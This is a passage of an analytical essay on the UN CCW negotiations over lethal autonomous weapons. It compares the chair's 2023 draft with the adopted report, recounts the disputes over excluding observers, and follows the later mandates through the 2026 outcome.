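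| Covers development? | Not in the prohibition | Yes | Yes |
| Targets | Limits where appropriate | Consider limits | Only objects that are military by nature |
| Civilians nearby | General IHL rules | Commander weighs the expected harm | Design the weapon to operate only where there are none |
| Human interruption | Where feasible | No express requirement | Possible at every stage |

The hypothetical munition could probably satisfy the American-led articles with the same precautions. Under Pakistan's proposal, it would need a link that lets a human interrupt it throughout the flight, and it could not operate near the clinic. It might not comply even in an empty desert, depending on whether launching it counts as human control over the decision to use force.

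Damico was stricter than the American-led group on some points. The six states asked developers to consider limits on targets and duration, while he wrote that developers must include such limits where appropriate. He also added the requirements on explainability and interruption, and left out the group's suggestion that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon to protect civilians.

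But the six states said more about design. They would forbid designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Moyes and Sohrabi argue in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023) that the group added little clarity about what it would prohibit beyond existing law. Even so, the group did cover development, so the need for American support does not fully explain why Damico left it out.

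### Was the draft too weak?

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), Stop Killer Robots wrote that the draft "fell short of providing legal rules" but contained useful policy elements, including the description of the weapons, the prohibition and the requirements for regulation. The campaign also reported that some states regarded the draft as a minimum.

Sri Lanka wanted paragraph 20 of Damico's draft to reflect ethics, human dignity and human rights law as well as IHL. It also asked him to move the requirements for predictability and explainability from paragraph 21 into the prohibition. This change would ban a weapon controlled by machine learning if its operators could not explain its choices. Damico's draft would instead require developers to include measures to make the weapon sufficiently explainable, and only "where appropriate".

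Sri Lanka (2023) insisted that states should not accept a standard for legal reviews weaker than Article 36. It had some reason to worry about Damico's wording. The Group's 2019 guiding principles require states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances", but paragraph 25 of the draft only required reviewers to "seek to assess" whether a weapon was capable of lawful use. A munition that is lawful to use in a desert but indiscriminate in a city could pass that test.

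The lack of binding rules is easier to defend. The mandate was to elaborate possible measures, and Stop Killer Robots itself had reported in March that Russia, India and Israel would not negotiate a treaty. A draft protocol would have had almost no chance of adoption. Damico also wrote that his elements did not rule out additional measures later, so states could accept them and still pursue a treaty.

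The draft had support from both sides of the treaty debate. On 15 May, Germany and the Philippines said on behalf of 52 states that it was "a very good basis for discussion" (*Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome*, 2023). The 52 included the United States and the United Kingdom as well as treaty supporters such as Austria and Mexico. Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the statement.

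## What did states adopt in May 2023, and what followed?

In May 2023 the Group adopted a short report with one prohibition, which covers only weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway, and a few limits for states to apply "where necessary". States settled much of the wording in private, and Damico accepted Russia's demand that observers leave the room for the final hours. Six months later the High Contracting Parties told the Group to work on elements of an instrument. By late 2026 the Group had agreed on a text, but states had still not committed to a treaty.

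### Damico sends the observers out

The argument over who could take part began before the last day. According to Stop Killer Robots, campaigners and the ICRC could not comment on the draft report, and Russia interrupted the EU several times until the EU had to stop speaking. When the formal meeting ended at 18:00 on Thursday, Damico invited a select group of states to a long informal meeting about the text. Informal talks continued through Friday 19 May, and Damico reopened the formal meeting at 17:50, ten minutes before it had to end.

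Stop Killer Robots says these talks were not streamed or recorded. However, UN Web TV's *9th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists nearly three hours of video for what should be the Friday morning meeting, and its *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists about the same for the afternoon. The Group may have done some of its work in public, or little may have happened in the room during filming.

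When its formal time ran out, the Group continued informally. Campaigners and the ICRC came into the room, and Russia again asked for them to be excluded. Many states objected, but Damico ruled that the campaigners and the ICRC had to leave. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) adds that observer states had to leave too. That year they were Angola, Iran and Singapore.

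Neither organisation reports what grounds Damico gave. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' adopted report, published in French as *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), lists 24 NGOs as participants and does not mention the exclusion.

He could have argued that observers' rights come from the formal rules of procedure, which do not apply in informal mode. But Russia had used much the same argument in July 2022, and he had ruled against it. He may have given up the observers' seats in 2023 to protect the report, because states were still negotiating it and Russia could still block everything. In 2022, he had already cut what Russia opposed before the question came up.

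Outsiders cannot tell which state removed which sentence. Stop Killer Robots blames Russia and other states investing in the weapons, but its members were not in the room at the end. The talks lasted until about 01:00 on Saturday, but officially the Group adopted the report on Friday 19 May, the date already in Damico's draft.

### What changed between the draft and the report

| Subject | Damico's draft | Adopted report |
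|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention | No description, only advice that any future one should allow for new technology |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if people cannot anticipate and control the effects in the circumstances | No use if the weapon is incapable of lawful use |
| Targets, duration, area and scale | Measures to control or limit them are compulsory "where appropriate" | States should limit them "where necessary" |
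| Operators | Training, procedures for switching functions on and off, and power to interrupt where feasible | Training and instructions |
| Predictability and explainability | Required to a sufficient degree | Nothing |
| Accountability | Five measures, including investigation of incidents | No measures of its own |
| Legal review | Assess whether the weapon is capable of lawful use | Determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |
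| Bias, civilian risk and ethics reviews | States should consider them | Nothing, apart from a general reference to ethics |

States repeatedly refer to weapons "based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", and the ICRC says this leaves the scope of their conclusions unsettled. With the description gone, a government could agree to every limit and then say that its own munition is not one of these weapons.

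Accountability is the most surprising omission, because Damico had thought in March that states could reach some conclusions on it. In the new report, states only stressed the importance of the Group's earlier conclusions and recalled the 2019 guiding principles. The earlier commitments on responsibility still stood, but states added nothing about how to investigate an unlawful strike or identify who was responsible.

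On legal review, however, states replaced Damico's weaker test with the established "some or all circumstances" test, which was closer to what Sri Lanka had wanted. They also kept his suggestion that governments voluntarily share best practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, objects that the report does not require a state to abandon a weapon its review finds unlawful, and only encourages the state to exchange best practices about it. This objection is fair about development, which the report does not forbid, but less fair about use, because states also agreed that they must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle.

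States also wrote that control over these weapons is necessary for complying with international humanitarian law. The 2022 report did not mention control. States did not specify, however, that a human must have this control. Damico had planned to attach his own summary of the discussions as an annex, but the adopted report's only annex is a list of documents.

### Is the prohibition circular?

Under the central rule, states must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL. Article 36 called this a "circular formulation" and Stop Killer Robots called it a "meaningless tautology". Both objected that the rule contains no test of its own. It bans a weapon only if existing law already ruled out every use of that weapon before the Group met.

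Damico's draft would have prohibited letting the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example search the whole valley for two hours. The adopted prohibition does not, because the same munition could be used lawfully over an empty desert. General IHL, which applies regardless of the report, might still forbid the attack.

The ICRC says the wording arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not all. It also objects that the rule covers only use, so a state may develop a weapon that would be unlawful by design, and that the rule does not address the ethical problem of targeting people. It concludes that the rule "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks".

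The reply is that even an obvious rule has some value once every party has accepted it, because it gives later negotiators a place to start and makes it awkward for governments to argue the opposite. The ICRC partly agrees, since it thinks the report's structure of prohibitions and limits could be the basis for new international rules.

This reply is weak for the prohibition itself, because no government had argued for using weapons that can never comply with the law, and Russia was already willing to prohibit them if the evidence was clear. The sentence about control is a better example. Israel had argued in March that IHL does not require human control, but in May it let the Group say that compliance requires some kind of control. Israel could still read that as control through programming and testing, but would find it harder to say that control is irrelevant.

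The limits on targets, duration, area and scale fall somewhere in between. Article 36 considered them the only significant content in the report, but called them "weakly formulated scraps". Russia had accepted similar controls in March on condition that each state set its own standards. The report's phrase "where necessary" lets states do this, so Russia conceded very little in May beyond what it had already offered.

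Stop Killer Robots went further and said the paragraph arguably weakens existing law, because states could decide that no limits are needed. That claim is probably too strong, since the paragraph begins with a duty to comply with international law, and a non-binding report cannot cancel that duty. But the ICRC thinks users must take these steps to comply with IHL, and by that standard "should" and "where necessary" understate the law.

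Summaries of the report also tend to drop its qualifications, which makes it less useful as a baseline if readers think it contains more than it does. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) leaves out "where necessary" and describes a ban on deployment that states had deleted.

### Why did Russia and the United States accept it?

Article 36 suspected that Russia, China, India and the United States allowed some content because a complete failure would have encouraged other states to start a treaty process elsewhere. The theory is hard to test because the final negotiations were private. It fits the result, which supporters of the CCW could cite as progress and which required little of the states that opposed new rules.

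Acheson thought it was time to leave. Acheson disagreed that the states developing these weapons must help write the rules, pointing out that governments worried about human suffering wrote most disarmament treaties with campaigners and the ICRC. Those treaties then influenced how states developed and used the weapons they covered. Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 also wanted to move to the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a decision.

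Many governments still wanted to use the CCW when the High Contracting Parties met in November. Varella and Acheson (2023) report in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that Costa Rica, speaking for a group of Latin American, Caribbean and European states, called a new protocol one possible route to a treaty. The group wanted to preserve "predictability, proportionality and explainability" as criteria, although predictability and explainability had been in Damico's draft and were later removed.

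China said it would support a treaty against fully autonomous lethal weapons when conditions were ripe and states had a common understanding of matters such as how to define the weapons. The Group had just failed to agree on a definition, so China's condition made a treaty unlikely soon. India and the United States supported dealing with the weapons in the CCW.

### From "a single set of measures" to "elements of an instrument"

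Damico had tried to settle the next mandate in May by recommending, in the GGE on LAWS draft, that the Group "develop, by consensus, a single set of measures". This would have made delegations work on one text. Until then, the Group's task had been to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, so delegations could keep presenting papers indefinitely. States removed the recommendation and asked the November meeting to decide on the Group's future work.

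Ambassador Federico Villegas of Argentina chaired that meeting. On the first day Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless observers spoke only in informal mode. More than twenty delegations defended the existing practice. Villegas offered several compromises, but Russia rejected them all, so he had to run the whole meeting informally. On the last day observers had to leave while states discussed the report and the mandate. Some of the talks ran so late that the building's energy-saving system reportedly switched off the lights.

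According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the Group was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The parties added the words "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. The Group would meet for ten days each year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. It was to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025".

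Damico can take some credit for the idea of one common text, because he had put it in writing six months earlier. But his recommendation did not include the word "instrument", which pointed more clearly to an agreement between states. The word "elements" may have come from his draft, from Chile and Mexico's 2022 treaty proposal, or from elsewhere. Villegas got the meeting to agree on a mandate despite the procedural dispute. Since states negotiated behind closed doors, the public record does not show who suggested the final words.

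Pressure from outside the CCW also gave states that preferred that forum a reason to show it was still making progress. On 1 November, two weeks before the meeting, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had also called for a treaty by 2026.

In May, Acheson had predicted that the new mandate would look more or less like the old one and that Russia would allow only ten days. Acheson was right about the ten days, although states now granted them for every year until the Review Conference, but only half right about the content. Varella and Acheson still thought the caveats gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations", whereas the Geneva Centre for Security Policy welcomed the mandate as "a concrete step" in a statement to the Group in March 2024 (GCSP (2024)). Both judgements hold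 up fairly well, because the Group later wrote a common text but states did not go on to negotiate a treaty.

### The Dutch chair and the rolling text

The November meeting reserved the Group's chair for the Eastern European Group, one of the blocs that share out UN posts. But Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands got the job, so states must have changed the arrangement afterwards. The problem with observers continued under him. In June 2024 he met them separately from states, and the ICRC and campaigners pointed out that earlier consultations had brought everyone together (Varella, 2024, *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW*). That November, Russia's demands again forced the annual meeting of the parties into informal mode (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

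In den Bosch developed the elements through a rolling text, which he revised and brought back to successive sessions. The version in the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) goes well beyond the 2023 report in its measures on control. One measure is to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. Damico had made this his test for the prohibition, but states replaced it with the circular rule.

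This measure would cover the radar munition even though it could be used lawfully somewhere. Its commander would have to limit its search enough to anticipate the effects. Timely deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms, which states had also cut from Damico's draft, are back as well. New measures include a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. Another would stop a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.

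These ideas had other sources besides Damico. The American-led group had used almost the same test before him, and many states had proposed similar limits. Still, the return of these ideas suggests that the cuts of May 2023 were not a final rejection. In March 2026, the ICRC was still dissatisfied with the prohibitions. It wanted a new instrument to specify which weapons cannot comply with IHL and to ban unpredictable ones (ICRC 2026), which the 2023 rule had failed to do.

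Brazil became one of the rolling text's main defenders. In September 2025 it told the Group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. It repeated this a year later for 47 countries and said that the Group's progress showed "a meaningful outcome is within reach". By then 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's parties, had supported negotiating from the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil's statements gave its national position under Damico's successor, and they defended the rolling text rather than the 2023 report.

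### The 2026 outcome

The Group's final session under the mandate opened on 31 August 2026 and ran a day longer than planned. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced on 5 September that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. States had failed to agree on a definition in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

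Brazil and six other states, including Austria and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations at the Review Conference in November, but did not succeed. On 21 November the conference gave the talks two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both mandates that Damico worked under also used the word "elaborate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less positively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".
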